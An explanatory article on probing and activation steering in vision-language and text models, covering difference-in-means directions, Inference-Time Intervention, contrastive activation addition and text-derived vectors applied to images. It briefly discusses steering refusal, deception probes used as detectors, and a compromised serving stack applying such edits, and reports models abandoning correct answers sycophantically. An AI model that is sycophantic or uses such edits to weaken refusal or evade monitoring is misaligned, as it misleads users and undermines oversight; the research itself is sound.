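# Reading and writing concept directions in vision-language models at inference time

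## What does it mean to read or write a concept direction?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. As it processes an input, it computes long lists of numbers, called vectors. Many concepts, such as an object, a colour or the refusal of a request, correspond to particular directions in the space of those vectors. Reading a concept direction means measuring how far a vector extends along it, in order to detect the concept. Writing, also called steering, means shifting the vector along the direction to suppress the concept or bring it out. Both require access to the running network, but neither changes the model's weights, which are the numbers fixed by training, so an operator can use either one on some requests and not others.

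### From image to answer

Most current VLMs have three parts in a row: a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. The encoder cuts the image into small square patches and computes one vector per patch. The projector, a much smaller network, converts these vectors to the width that the language model uses. The converted vectors, called image tokens, join the vectors for the words of the question in the language model's input sequence. *Concepts Are Distributions* (Bhattacharjee, 2026) uses LLaVA-1.5, an open model whose encoder divides each image into a 24-by-24 grid, giving 576 image tokens. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies Google's Gemma-3-4B, whose encoder produces 4,096 patch vectors, which the model pools into 256 image tokens. These pass through 34 language-model layers as vectors of 2,560 numbers each.

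The vector that a token holds after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, describe the path of a token through the layers as a running sum, the residual stream. Each layer takes the current vector, computes an update and adds it:

x(next) = x + update

Part of the update comes from attention, which lets one token's vector draw on the vectors of other tokens. Attention carries information about the dog from the image tokens to the last token of the question, where the answer begins. Writing a concept direction is simple because each layer adds its update to the stream. An experimenter can add a vector in the same way, and every later layer receives it.

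After the last layer, the model chooses the next token. It stores one vector w for each token in its vocabulary and scores that token by the dot product w·h, where h is the final hidden state of the last token in the sequence. The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decoder-as-a-Probe* that this makes the language model itself a classifier whose classes are the possible next tokens. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the model picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats. *LRCP* (2026), a paper on making VLMs more efficient, divides this process into prefill, where the model processes all image and text tokens of the prompt in one pass, and generation, where it produces the answer one token at a time.

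Some models differ from this design. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen3-VL also feeds features from several encoder layers into several layers of the language model, so editing the image tokens at the input does not change the features added later. Other models have no vision encoder. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) names Fuyu and Gemma 4 as models that project raw pixel patches straight into the language model, though the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists a separate encoder for every size except the "unified" 12-billion-parameter one. Reading and writing require only a language model with hidden states, which all of these designs have.

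### Concepts as directions

A concept direction is a vector v in hidden-state space along which a concept varies. Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose one image token from a photograph of a dog has the hidden state h = (3, 1, 2), and the direction for "dog" is v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The length of v is 1, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Researchers usually scale directions to this length so that the length of v doesn't affect the size of a reading.

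Reading and writing concept directions both assume the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a network represents a concept as a direction and the degree of the concept as distance along it. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) separates several claims that go by this name, including that a linear classifier can detect the concept in hidden states, that moving hidden states along the direction changes the output to match, and that hidden states are sums of concept vectors. Reading depends on the first claim and writing on the second, and either can hold for a model without the other.

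*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version of the assumption, that networks encode some features as directions, from a strong version, that they encode all or nearly all features that way. The weak version is enough for most of what follows, and it has direct support in VLMs. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) averaged the hidden states of the image tokens in LLaVA-NeXT and found that a linear classifier could sort the averages into ImageNet's thousand categories about as well as classifiers built on dedicated image encoders. The strong version is doubtful. Rajaram and colleagues cite the days of the week as something that language models appear to encode non-linearly. In addition, a space of 2,560 dimensions holds at most 2,560 mutually perpendicular directions, while the vocabulary of Qwen3-VL-4B,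 a model of that width, has 151,936 entries. Many directions must therefore overlap, and *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) concludes from this that an intervention on one concept will disturb others.

The simplest way to find a direction is the difference in means. Collect hidden states from inputs with the concept and from inputs without it, average each group, and subtract:

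v = mean(with concept) − mean(without concept)

If the average over dog images is (2, 2, 2) and the average over images without dogs is (0.5, 0, 2), the difference is (1.5, 2, 0). Dividing this by its length, 2.5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) of the running example. The third number is 0 because it is the same in both averages. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) use a similar method, but they subtract the average over all hidden states to remove what images share regardless of what they show.

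The other common source is a linear probe, a classifier trained on labelled hidden states to predict whether the concept is present. It computes the probability as sigmoid(h·w + b), where the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the weights w and the offset b to fit the labels. The vector w is the same size as h and, scaled to length 1, serves as the concept direction. The difference in means joins the centres of the two groups, whereas w is perpendicular to the boundary that best separates them. These directions can differ, and the one that detects the concept more accurately can be less effective for steering the model.

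### The operations

Reading a direction means taking the dot product h·v, which in the example is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 2.6. This number has little meaning on its own and must be compared with readings from known cases. The average dog image above has a reading of 2.8 and the average image without a dog has a reading of 0.3, so a detector with a threshold halfway between them, at 1.55, would report a dog here. Since every token has its own reading, a detector for whole images also needs a rule for combining the readings, such as taking the average or the maximum over the image tokens.

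The basic way to write is to add a multiple of the direction:

h′ = h + αv

The number α is the steering strength. With α = 2, the hidden state becomes (4.2, 2.6, 2) and the reading rises to 4.6. For a direction of length 1, the reading changes by exactly α. A positive α is used for elicitation, which means bringing out a concept that is weak or missing in the output, and a negative α suppresses the concept. Steering along one direction also changes the readings of directions that overlap with it. If "cat" had the direction u = (0, 0.6, 0.8), then v·u would be 0.48, and adding 2v would also raise the cat reading from 2.2 to 3.16.

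A fixed α is hard to carry from one setting to another, because hidden states differ greatly in length between models and layers. The length of h, written ‖h‖, is √14 or about 3.74 in the example, so 2v is a large push, while for a hidden state of length 200 it would hardly register. Many methods therefore add relative to the length:

h′ = h + α‖h‖v

With α = 0.5, this adds 1.87v and brings the reading to 4.47. De Senneville and colleagues scale α similarly, using the length of the average image token in the region they edit. Li and colleagues instead multiply α by the standard deviation of readings along the direction, so α gives the size of the edit in standard deviations.

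Ablation removes the part of the hidden state that lies along the direction:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

Here ablation gives (3, 1, 2) − 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.44, −1.08, 2), whose reading is 0. Ablation is the standard way to suppress a concept, and unlike subtracting a fixed amount, it adapts to each token. The average image without a dog has a reading of 0.3. Subtracting 2.6v would push that reading to −2.3, which is unusual for either group, whereas ablation removes only the 0.3. However, zero is not always a neutral value. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) measures readings from the average hidden state and ablates only the departure from it. In the dog example, with equal numbers of images in the two groups, that would leave a reading of 1.55 and a hidden state of (2.37, 0.16, 2).

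Gating joins a reading to a write. The system measures h·v, or consults a separate classifier, and intervenes only if the result passes a threshold τ:

h′ = h − (h·v)v if h·v > τ, otherwise h′ = h

With τ = 1.55, the gate ablates the token from the dog photograph and leaves the average token without a dog unchanged. The gate can use a different direction from the write, and it can decide for each token or once for the whole request. Gating spares harmless inputs the side effects of steering, but only when the detector classifies them correctly.

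### Layer, tokens, strength and timing

The formulas do not specify where, when or how strongly to apply them, and results depend heavily on these choices. The best layer is rarely obvious in advance. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) used the earliest language-model layer at which probes were accurate. In LLaVA-NeXT, Rajaram and colleagues found that steering image tokens worked better in earlier layers. When they set all image tokens to zero after layer 12, the coherence of the model's descriptions barely changed, which suggests that the information had already moved to the text tokens and that later edits to image tokens would have little effect. Ablating a direction at a single layer can also fail, because later layers can add the component back. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) found a direction at layer 40 of a text model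 and therefore removed it at all 80 layers.

The choice of which tokens to edit affects when the edit happens. One can edit every image token, only those that cover an object, or the last token of the prompt. Image tokens pass through the model during the prefill, so they are edited once, and the edit affects the answer through attention. Li and colleagues steer during generation, which requires intervening again on each new token. Srivastav, who steered text models from one language to another, compared intervening during the prefill, during generation and during both, and used both for the main experiments.

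Stronger steering usually makes the concept more prominent in the output but degrades the rest of the response. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of steering methods on text models, found that larger steering vectors made responses follow the user's instructions less well with every method. In Srivastav's experiments, a small Qwen model answered 92% of 200 school science questions correctly without steering. Moderate steering from English to Chinese reduced this to 80.5%, mostly because answers lost the required format. Under strong steering, every response was in Chinese and none contained a valid answer. Studies of steering therefore also measure utility, the model's performance on ordinary tasks. To compare edits across layers and methods, Srivastav reports the size of the edit relative to the hidden state, ‖h′ − h‖/‖h‖. Adding 2v in the dog example gives 2/3.74,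 or 0.53.

### Testing a reading and testing a write

The usual score for a detector is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random positive case gets a higher reading than a random negative one. Suppose three images with dogs have readings of 2.6, 1.9 and 0.9, and three without have 1.2, 0.3 and −0.4. The dog image has the higher reading in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.9 and 1.2, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Wu and colleagues tested detection of 500 concepts in text and found almost the same average AUROC for the two basic kinds of direction, 0.942 for the difference in means and 0.940 for linear probes.

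The AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so it is convenient for comparing detectors but incomplete as a guide to using one. It also does not reflect how rare the concept is. If only one input in a hundred is positive, a detector that catches 90% of positive cases and wrongly flags 5% of negative ones raises between five and six false alarms for every correct detection. When the detector is used as a gate, each false alarm triggers an unnecessary intervention.

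A write needs a different test, because almost any large enough disturbance changes what a model produces. If the word "dog" disappears from a caption after an edit, the cause might be the dog direction or general damage. The random-direction control repeats the intervention with a random vector of equal size. In thousands of dimensions, such a vector is nearly perpendicular to the concept direction (the typical cosine is about 0.02 at a width of 2,560), so it causes a comparable disturbance but contains almost none of the concept. If the concept direction has a much larger effect than the random vector, general damage is unlikely to be the cause. Srivastav's language direction raised the share of Chinese characters in a Qwen model's output to 0.994 at one layer, compared with 0.027 for the random vector. In LLaVA-1.5, Bhattacharjee projected object directions out of the image tokens that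 covered the object. The object disappeared from 39.3% of captions, compared with 0.7% for a random direction of matched size.

A random direction is not always a neutral baseline. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one lowered the rate of the target behaviour by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at double that strength. The chosen direction had a much larger effect, but a single random vector may not be typical, so several make a better comparison. The control edit also needs to match the concept edit in size. A random unit vector normally captures very little of a hidden state, so ablating it can be a much milder edit than ablating the concept direction, which makes a null result weaker evidence. *From Behavior to Mechanism* partly addressed this by checking that the random ablation affected the output. It changed the wording of 42 out of 50 completions in one half of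 the experiment and 44 out of 50 in the other, while the behaviour under study persisted.

All of these operations need access to hidden states. Researchers have this access for models with public weights, and companies have it for models they run, but customers of a commercial service normally see only the model's text output. The need for access also limits misuse. Bhattacharjee notes that an attacker who can only supply images cannot make such edits, but one who has compromised the software that serves the model could.

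## Where did inference-time intervention come from?

In the late 2010s, researchers developed ways to read concept directions in image classifiers to explain what the classifiers respond to. Writing directions into language models came later and became common in 2022 and 2023. Work on VLMs then borrowed both techniques. Most of these methods use the arithmetic described above, but they differ in how they find a direction and where in the network they add it.

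### Concept activation vectors

An image classifier takes a photograph and computes a score for each class in a fixed list. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) wanted to measure whether a concept people understand, such as "striped", affects the score for a class such as "zebra". They collected a set of photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, passed both through the classifier and recorded the hidden states at one layer. They then trained a linear probe to separate the two sets and called its direction the concept activation vector. In some cases, 30 images from a search engine were enough to find one.

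Next, they calculated how the zebra score would change if the hidden state moved a tiny distance along the vector. This is a directional derivative:

S = ∇s · v

Here s is the zebra score, and its gradient ∇s lists how fast the score changes with each entry of the hidden state. If the gradient for one image is (0.5, −0.2, 1) and the vector is (0.6, 0.8, 0), then S = 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14, so a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score. The result for the whole class is the fraction of zebra images with a positive S. The calculation predicts the effect of a very small write without carrying one out.

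In two widely used classifiers, the concept "red" influenced predictions of fire engines, and "striped" influenced predictions of zebras. The concept "female" also influenced predictions of aprons, which revealed a bias in the networks. Kim and colleagues also tested a model that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. A sign of moderate disease influenced its predictions of mild disease, which was consistent with the model's tendency to grade mild cases as moderate.

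Any set of images, even a random one, produces a vector, so a vector alone doesn't show that the model represents a concept. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times, with different random photographs. They kept a concept only if its score consistently differed from 0.5. This test removed a spurious result in which "dotted" seemed to matter for zebras. The random-direction control in steering experiments guards against a similar error.

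### The first steering vectors in text models

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) trace the idea of writing along a direction to image generators. Work from 2016 shifted these models' internal vectors along a direction that corresponds to smiling. An early method for text, the Plug and Play Language Model, used a separate classifier to work out how to change the hidden states. It was slow because it needed repeated forward and backward passes through the network.

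Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, tested how well a single added vector could control a model without changing its weights. They used the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers. For each target sentence, they added a random vector to the hidden states and adjusted it step by step to make the sentence as probable as possible. With this vector added, GPT-2 reproduced the sentence from an empty prompt. Vectors added at layer 6 or 7 recovered sentences of up to 128 tokens almost perfectly, scoring above 99 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap between texts. Vectors added at the input scored 34, and vectors added just before the output scored 7.

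Each of these vectors encodes one sentence. To obtain a direction for sentiment, Subramani and colleagues subtracted the mean vector for 100 negative sentences from Yelp reviews from the mean vector for 100 positive ones. They added 1.5 times the result to the vector for a sentence describing some desserts as bland, and the model generated a sentence describing them as tasty. Steering towards negative sentiment worked less well. At a strength of 1.5, a sentence praising the taste of something turned into repeated words about bitterness, and a fluent negative sentence appeared only at 2.0. The experiment showed that simple vector arithmetic works inside a fixed model, but each sentence to be changed needed its own round of optimisation.

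### Inference-Time Intervention

Li and colleagues avoided this optimisation by computing directions from hidden states that the model produces anyway. They tested LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Probes on the model's hidden states were about 40 percentage points more accurate than its answers. The network apparently contained information about the truth that did not reach the output, so strengthening that information might improve the answers.

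The method, Inference-Time Intervention, acts on attention heads. The attention step in each layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, and each head produces a short vector that contributes to the layer's update. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in total. The procedure has five steps:

1. Arrange TruthfulQA into 5,918 pairs of a question and an answer, each with a label for true or false.
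2. Run every pair through the model, record each head's output at the last token, and train one linear probe per head on four fifths of the data. On the remaining fifth, many heads did no better than chance, while the best one, in layer 14, classified 83.3% of pairs correctly.
3. Rank the heads by this accuracy and select the best. Li and colleagues settled on 48.
4. For each selected head, compute a truthful direction θ, the difference in means between true and false answers.
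5. Measure σ, the standard deviation of the readings along θ, and shift the head's output z at every token the model generates:

z′ = z + ασθ

If the readings of one head have a standard deviation of 0.2, a strength of α = 15 moves its output by 3 along the truthful direction. A shift of fifteen standard deviations is very large for a single head, but the method applies it to fewer than one head in twenty. Because the shift is the same for every input, the method only adds one constant vector per layer, which takes almost no computation. An operator can also store these vectors in the model's bias terms, but the intervention then becomes an edit to the weights.

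TruthfulQA scores answers for both truth and informativeness, because a model could be perfectly truthful by declining to comment on every question. The main metric multiplies the two rates. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, the intervention raised this combined score from 32.5% to 65.1%. The paper's abstract reports this score as truthfulness, but the rate of true answers alone rose from 32.7% to 66.6%. On Vicuna, another model derived from LLaMA, true answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6% and the combined score from 51.5% to 74.0%. Dividing the combined score by the rate of true answers shows that the share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%. As Li and colleagues increased α, the model answered more questions with "I have no comment", and the combined score rose and then fell.

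The ablations, which changed one part of the method at a time, had a lasting influence. With the best strength for each direction, the combined score on LLaMA-7B was 42.3% for the difference in means, 34.8% for the probe's weight vector and 31.2% for a random direction, compared with 30.5% without intervention. The probes' directions steered much less well than the difference in means, but the probes were useful for choosing heads, since shifting all heads gave only 35.4%. Li and colleagues also applied the directions from TruthfulQA to three other question sets without adjustment. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

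These measurements are dated, since current models are far more capable than LLaMA-7B. Researchers still use the method and have since varied almost every part of it.

### From a pair of prompts to character traits

Turner and colleagues independently developed Activation Addition in 2023, using just one pair of prompts to make a steering vector. To steer towards positive sentiment, they ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the residual stream at one layer for each, and subtracted the second recording from the first. They multiplied the difference by a chosen strength and added it to the residual stream at the start of the user's prompt. The method needs no labels, probes or training. In GPT-2-XL, a vector for weddings raised the share of outputs containing a wedding-related word from about 2% to more than 90% at the best layer. Effects on subtler properties were smaller. In OPT,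 an open model from Meta, a steering vector lowered the average toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 but made the text less fluent and less relevant to the prompt.

A single pair of prompts differs in many ways besides the intended concept, and all of these differences end up in the vector. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, noted that Activation Addition did not work consistently across behaviours or prompts. Their own method averages over hundreds of pairs. Each pair consists of the same multiple-choice question followed by a different answer letter, one for the behaviour and one for its opposite. They take the hidden state at the letter, compute the difference within each pair and average:

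v = mean of [h(question, behaviour) − h(question, opposite)]

Subtraction cancels everything the two prompts share, and averaging reduces what is specific to any one question. The answer letters differ within each pair, but they cancel across the dataset if each letter stands for the behaviour about equally often. At inference time, the method adds v to every token after the user's prompt. Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours in Llama 2 Chat, including sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy), refusal and hallucination. Although the vectors came from multiple-choice questions, they also affected freely written answers. Large multipliers again degraded the text.

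*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) combined reading and writing in a single research programme. To read a concept, such as truthfulness, the researchers put short texts into a prompt about the amount of that concept in the text and recorded the hidden state at the last token. They subtracted these hidden states in pairs and used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the differences varied most. The method needs labels only to decide which end of the direction means "more", and between 5 and 128 texts are typically enough.

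Zou and colleagues tested Llama 2 models of three sizes on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions. When they scored the options by their probability, the models chose the right answer 32.3% of the time on average. Choosing the option with the highest reading for truthfulness raised accuracy to as much as 60.7%. Writing recovered only part of this difference. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding a fixed honesty vector raised accuracy from 35.9% to 42.4%, and adding a contrast vector raised it to 54.0%. The contrast vector is the difference between the hidden states from two extra runs of each input, one with an instruction to be truthful and one with an instruction to be untruthful. This method takes more than three times the computation.

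Zou and colleagues also set out a standard of evidence for directions. Accurately reading a concept from a direction isn't sufficient, because it shows only a correlation. For example, their lie detector, built from the honesty direction, also responded when the model merely discussed the consequences of lying, and their immorality detector responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless text. Steering shows that the direction can influence behaviour, removing it tests whether the behaviour depends on it, and restoring it after removal tests whether it is enough to bring the behaviour back.

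Researchers later found that refusal in text models depends largely on one direction. Others found new uses for steering vectors. Conditional activation steering applies a vector only to inputs that meet a condition, and concept injection adds one to test whether a model can report the change.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits found by an automated pipeline. As described in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, by Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), the pipeline starts from a plain-language description of a trait, generates responses with and without the trait, and filters them. The vector is the difference in means between the two groups. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the same vector can be used to monitor and suppress a trait, including one that is an unwanted side effect of further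 training. Later work extracted ten such vectors, two for each of the "Big Five" dimensions of personality, and combined them by addition.

Kelkar and colleagues tested whether a vector has to target sycophancy to reduce it. They took ready-made vectors for general roles, such as Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate, and compared them with a contrastive activation addition vector built from about 2,000 examples of sycophancy. Each test question gave a user's opinion on a philosophical issue and two possible answers, one of which agreed with the user. They measured sycophancy as the log-probability of the agreeing answer minus that of the other. On average, the three role vectors reduced sycophancy 68% as much as the purpose-built vector in Gemma 2 27B and 98% as much in Qwen 3 32B, although they were nearly perpendicular to it. Different directions can have similar effects on behaviour, so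 it is risky to treat any one of them as the only direction for sycophancy.

The result for Qwen is weaker than it looks because ten random vectors of the same size also reduced sycophancy, by 0.76 on average with a standard deviation of 0.91. The three roles reduced it by only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations more than that average. In Gemma, random vectors had almost no effect. The role names were also an unreliable guide to which steering direction would reduce sycophancy. Steering towards Scientist reduced it in Gemma, but steering away from Scientist reduced it in Qwen.

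### Steering sycophancy through attention heads

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) returns to the design of Inference-Time Intervention. It studies cases in which a model answers correctly, then switches to a wrong answer after the user expresses doubt. On TruthfulQA, Gemma-3-4B changed 40.7% of its correct first answers to wrong ones, and Llama-3.2-3B changed 51.7%.

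They trained probes on the residual stream, the individual attention heads, and the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform each token's vector separately after the attention step. Probes on Gemma's residual stream reached 99.6% accuracy and those on its MLPs 97.3%, but steering there helped little or not at all. When they steered selected attention heads along the probe directions, the share of correct answers that the model abandoned fell to 34.4% in Gemma and 25.0% in Llama. Accuracy after the user's challenge rose from 42.6% to 53.6% in Gemma and from 37.2% to 49.3% in Llama, while the accuracy of first answers changed little.

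Random directions on the heads raised the rate to 45.1% in Gemma but lowered it to 42.7% in Llama, so about a third of the improvement in Llama might come from disturbing the heads in any direction. The heads with the most accurate probes attended mainly to the later part of the conversation, where the user objects and the model begins to apologise, while the heads with the least accurate probes spread their attention more evenly. Steering may therefore produce the rest of the improvement by weakening the objection's influence on the second answer. Genadi and colleagues acknowledge that attention patterns are only correlational evidence.

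They also compared their direction with Li and colleagues' truthful direction. The two shared only about a third of their top 32 heads, and their average cosine was −0.22. Steering towards truth improved both first and second answers but hardly changed how often the model switched answers under pressure. Giving the right answer and keeping to it under pressure therefore appear to depend on partly separate features.

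### Is steering better than prompting?

Prompting can change a model's behavior without access to its hidden states, so the fairest test of steering is to compare it with a good prompt. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues made this comparison on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They used a language model to write a prompt for each concept, and they tuned the strength of each steering method on five instructions and tested it on five others. A judge model then rated each response from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is 0 if any rating is 0.

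Prompting scored 0.894 on average. The difference in means scored 0.239 and linear probes 0.098, even though both were almost perfect at detecting the same concepts. The best steering method, ReFT-r1, scored 0.543. It trains a direction to detect the concept and produce text about it at the same time. Prompting also improved with model size, from about 0.7 to 1.07, while the steering methods did not. Sparse autoencoders, networks trained to split hidden states into many rarely active components, scored 0.165. The ranking among steering methods is still in dispute. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) used AxBench's ratings with text from Stack Exchange forums and concluded that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

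Results for steering are more favourable in other studies. In the table below, higher numbers mean better performance or more of the intended behaviour, except in the two rows on abandoned answers.

| Study | Measure | Neither | Prompting | Steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | True and informative answers, LLaMA-7B | 30.5% | 49.5% | 43.5% | 51.4% |
| Panickssery and colleagues | Probability of the hallucinating answer, Llama 2 13B | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
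| Panickssery and colleagues | Probability of the refusing answer, Llama 2 13B | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Wu and colleagues | Overall score from 0 to 2, difference in means | not reported | 0.894 | 0.239 | not reported |
| Genadi and colleagues | Correct answers abandoned, Gemma-3-4B | 40.7% | 40.7% | 34.4% | not reported |
| Genadi and colleagues | Correct answers abandoned, Llama-3.2-3B | 51.7% | 37.5% | 25.0% | not reported |

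The difference probably comes from the tasks. AxBench mostly tests whether a model can work a named subject into its answer, which is easy to request in words. An instruction may fail to change a model's tendency toward hallucination or sycophancy. Zou and colleagues likewise found that asking Llama 2 to be more truthful did not improve its accuracy on TruthfulQA. The prompts also differ in strength. Li and colleagues used a prompt with worked examples from the benchmark, which beat steering, while Genadi and colleagues used a short general instruction. Steering and prompting can be combined, but the row on refusal shows that this isn't always better than prompting alone.

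### How well do directions transfer?

A fixed vector pushes every input the same way, whatever it already contains. The advantage of contrast vectors, which the system computes separately for each input, suggests that the best push varies between inputs. Average results can hide this variation, as well as failures for whole behaviours. For example, in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, adding the sycophancy vector of Panickssery and colleagues lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60.

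Transfer to new data is uneven too. When Genadi and colleagues applied their intervention to other question sets, the share of answers Gemma abandoned fell from 52.0% to 44.4% on MMLU but only from 52.4% to 51.5% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Llama improved more on ARC than on MMLU, where a system prompt worked about as well as steering.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested detection and steering on unfamiliar data in Llama-3.1-8B. Several of their deception probes had an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out examples of the same kind as the training data. Most stayed above 0.95 on a test in which, as in training, identical answers were deceptive or not depending only on the context. The best reached 0.706 on role-playing scenarios in which the answers themselves differed. They note that larger models have given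 better results on the same scenarios.

Their steering experiments included a direction for high-stakes situations, such as a dam at risk of failing. On examples like those in training, strong steering raised a judge model's rating of how high-stakes the responses were from 4.08 to 7.54 out of 10. On real conversations from another dataset, the rating rose only from 1.67 to 2.38, although the direction still had a large effect on the model's yes-or-no judgement of whether the situation was high-stakes.

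## How is a direction found in a vision-language model, and do directions from text work on images?

The difference in means works the same way in a VLM as in a text model, except that either the image or the prompt can vary between the two groups. As in text models, the direction also captures any unwanted difference between the groups, and these differences depend on whether the image or the prompt varies.

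### Four kinds of contrast

| Contrast | Example | What else can enter the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Images with and without the concept | Street scenes with and without a pedestrian | Backgrounds and objects that accompany the concept, or traces of image editing |
| The same image, intact and degraded | A photograph and a blurred copy | The blur or noise itself |
| The same image with different prompts | A request for a careful description and a request for a quick one | The wording and length of the prompts |
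| Text alone | Words such as "left" and other words from the same sentences | Grammar, and whatever distinguishes text from images inside the model |

The most direct method is to compare images with and without a concept, but photographs of dogs also tend to contain grass. Suppose the third number in the earlier dog example stands for grass, and the average dog photograph is (2, 2, 3). Subtracting the average for photographs without dogs, (0.5, 0, 2), now gives (1.5, 2, 1), which scales to (0.56, 0.74, 0.37). Because the direction now includes grass, an empty lawn would get a higher "dog" reading than an empty room, and steering towards "dog" could also make the model mention grass.

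Paired images reduce this problem. For object concepts, Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, used pairs from image-editing datasets, where one picture is an edited copy of the other. They averaged the differences over 100 pairs per concept. The subtraction cancels most of the scene, although the editing may leave its own traces.

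Degrading an image removes visual information of every kind, so this contrast suits broad properties, such as reliance on the image, better than single objects. Some kinds of damage also have a meaning, as blur can indicate motion. When de Senneville and colleagues removed a direction for "blurry" from the tokens covering a taxi, the model described the taxi as stopped instead of moving. A direction built from sharp and blurred copies could therefore contain information about motion.

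When two prompts are paired with the same image, the image itself cancels exactly in the difference between their activations. In most VLMs, the image comes before the question and each token can attend only to earlier ones, so the image tokens' activations are identical under both prompts and a usable difference appears only at the text tokens. PaliGemma 2, a VLM from Google, is an exception because its image and question tokens attend to each other.

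### Steering vision with vectors from text

Contrasts are easiest to get from text, and developers build most VLMs by training an existing language model, the backbone, further on images. In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested whether vectors from the backbone still work after this training. They took vectors from two Gemma 2 models and added them to the VLMs built on those models, PaliGemma 2 with 3 and 10 billion parameters. They did the same with Llama 3.1 8B and the VLM built on it, Idefics3 with 8 billion parameters.

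A small experiment suggested that directions from text can work on images. The researchers showed the larger PaliGemma 2 a yellow-orange image and added a text-derived vector for "red" to the image tokens at layer 20. As they increased the vector's strength, the most probable colour word changed from yellow to orange and then, above a strength of about 75, to red.

For the main experiments they wrote a small set of sentences for each of four visual concepts: spatial relations, counting, attributes and entities. Each sentence contained an anchor word that expressed the concept. They then found a vector in three ways:

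- Mean shift is the difference in means between the anchor words and the other words in the same sentences.
- The linear probe learns to separate the same two groups. Hidden states have more entries than there are sentences, so the researchers first compressed them to half as many dimensions as sentences.
- The sparse autoencoder method selects the components most active on the anchor words. A language model, o3-mini, discards the irrelevant ones, and the average of the rest is the vector. Each concept had fewer than ten relevant components out of 16,000 or 32,000.

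Gan and colleagues tested on CV-Bench, a benchmark of questions about images. For each task, they used 500 to 600 training questions to choose the layer and strength, and kept 150 for testing. For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o wrote 30 instructions, and they used the one that did best on the same training questions. The table gives accuracy with the mean-shift vector for each set of tokens they edited.

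| Model and task | No steering | Text tokens | Image tokens | Both | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 3B, spatial relations | 76.0% | 83.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| PaliGemma 2 10B, spatial relations | 79.3% | 83.3% | 78.7% | 83.3% | 77.3% |
| Idefics3 8B, spatial relations | 73.3% | 80.0% | 76.7% | 80.7% | 75.3% |
| PaliGemma 2 3B, counting | 59.3% | 60.0% | 62.0% | 62.0% | 60.7% |
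| PaliGemma 2 10B, counting | 63.3% | 64.0% | 64.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Idefics3 8B, counting | 59.3% | 60.0% | 60.7% | 60.7% | 59.3% |

The largest gain on spatial relations was 7.3 percentage points, or 11 more correct answers out of 150. The largest gain on counting was 3.3 points, or five answers. The paper's abstract attributes this gain to mean shift, but it came from the sparse autoencoder, and mean shift gained at most 2.7 points. Chance could explain differences of this size. The improvement on spatial relations is more convincing because it appears in all three models, but most of it came from editing the question's tokens. The vector may work mainly by strengthening the question's reference to position, with little change to what the image tokens represent.

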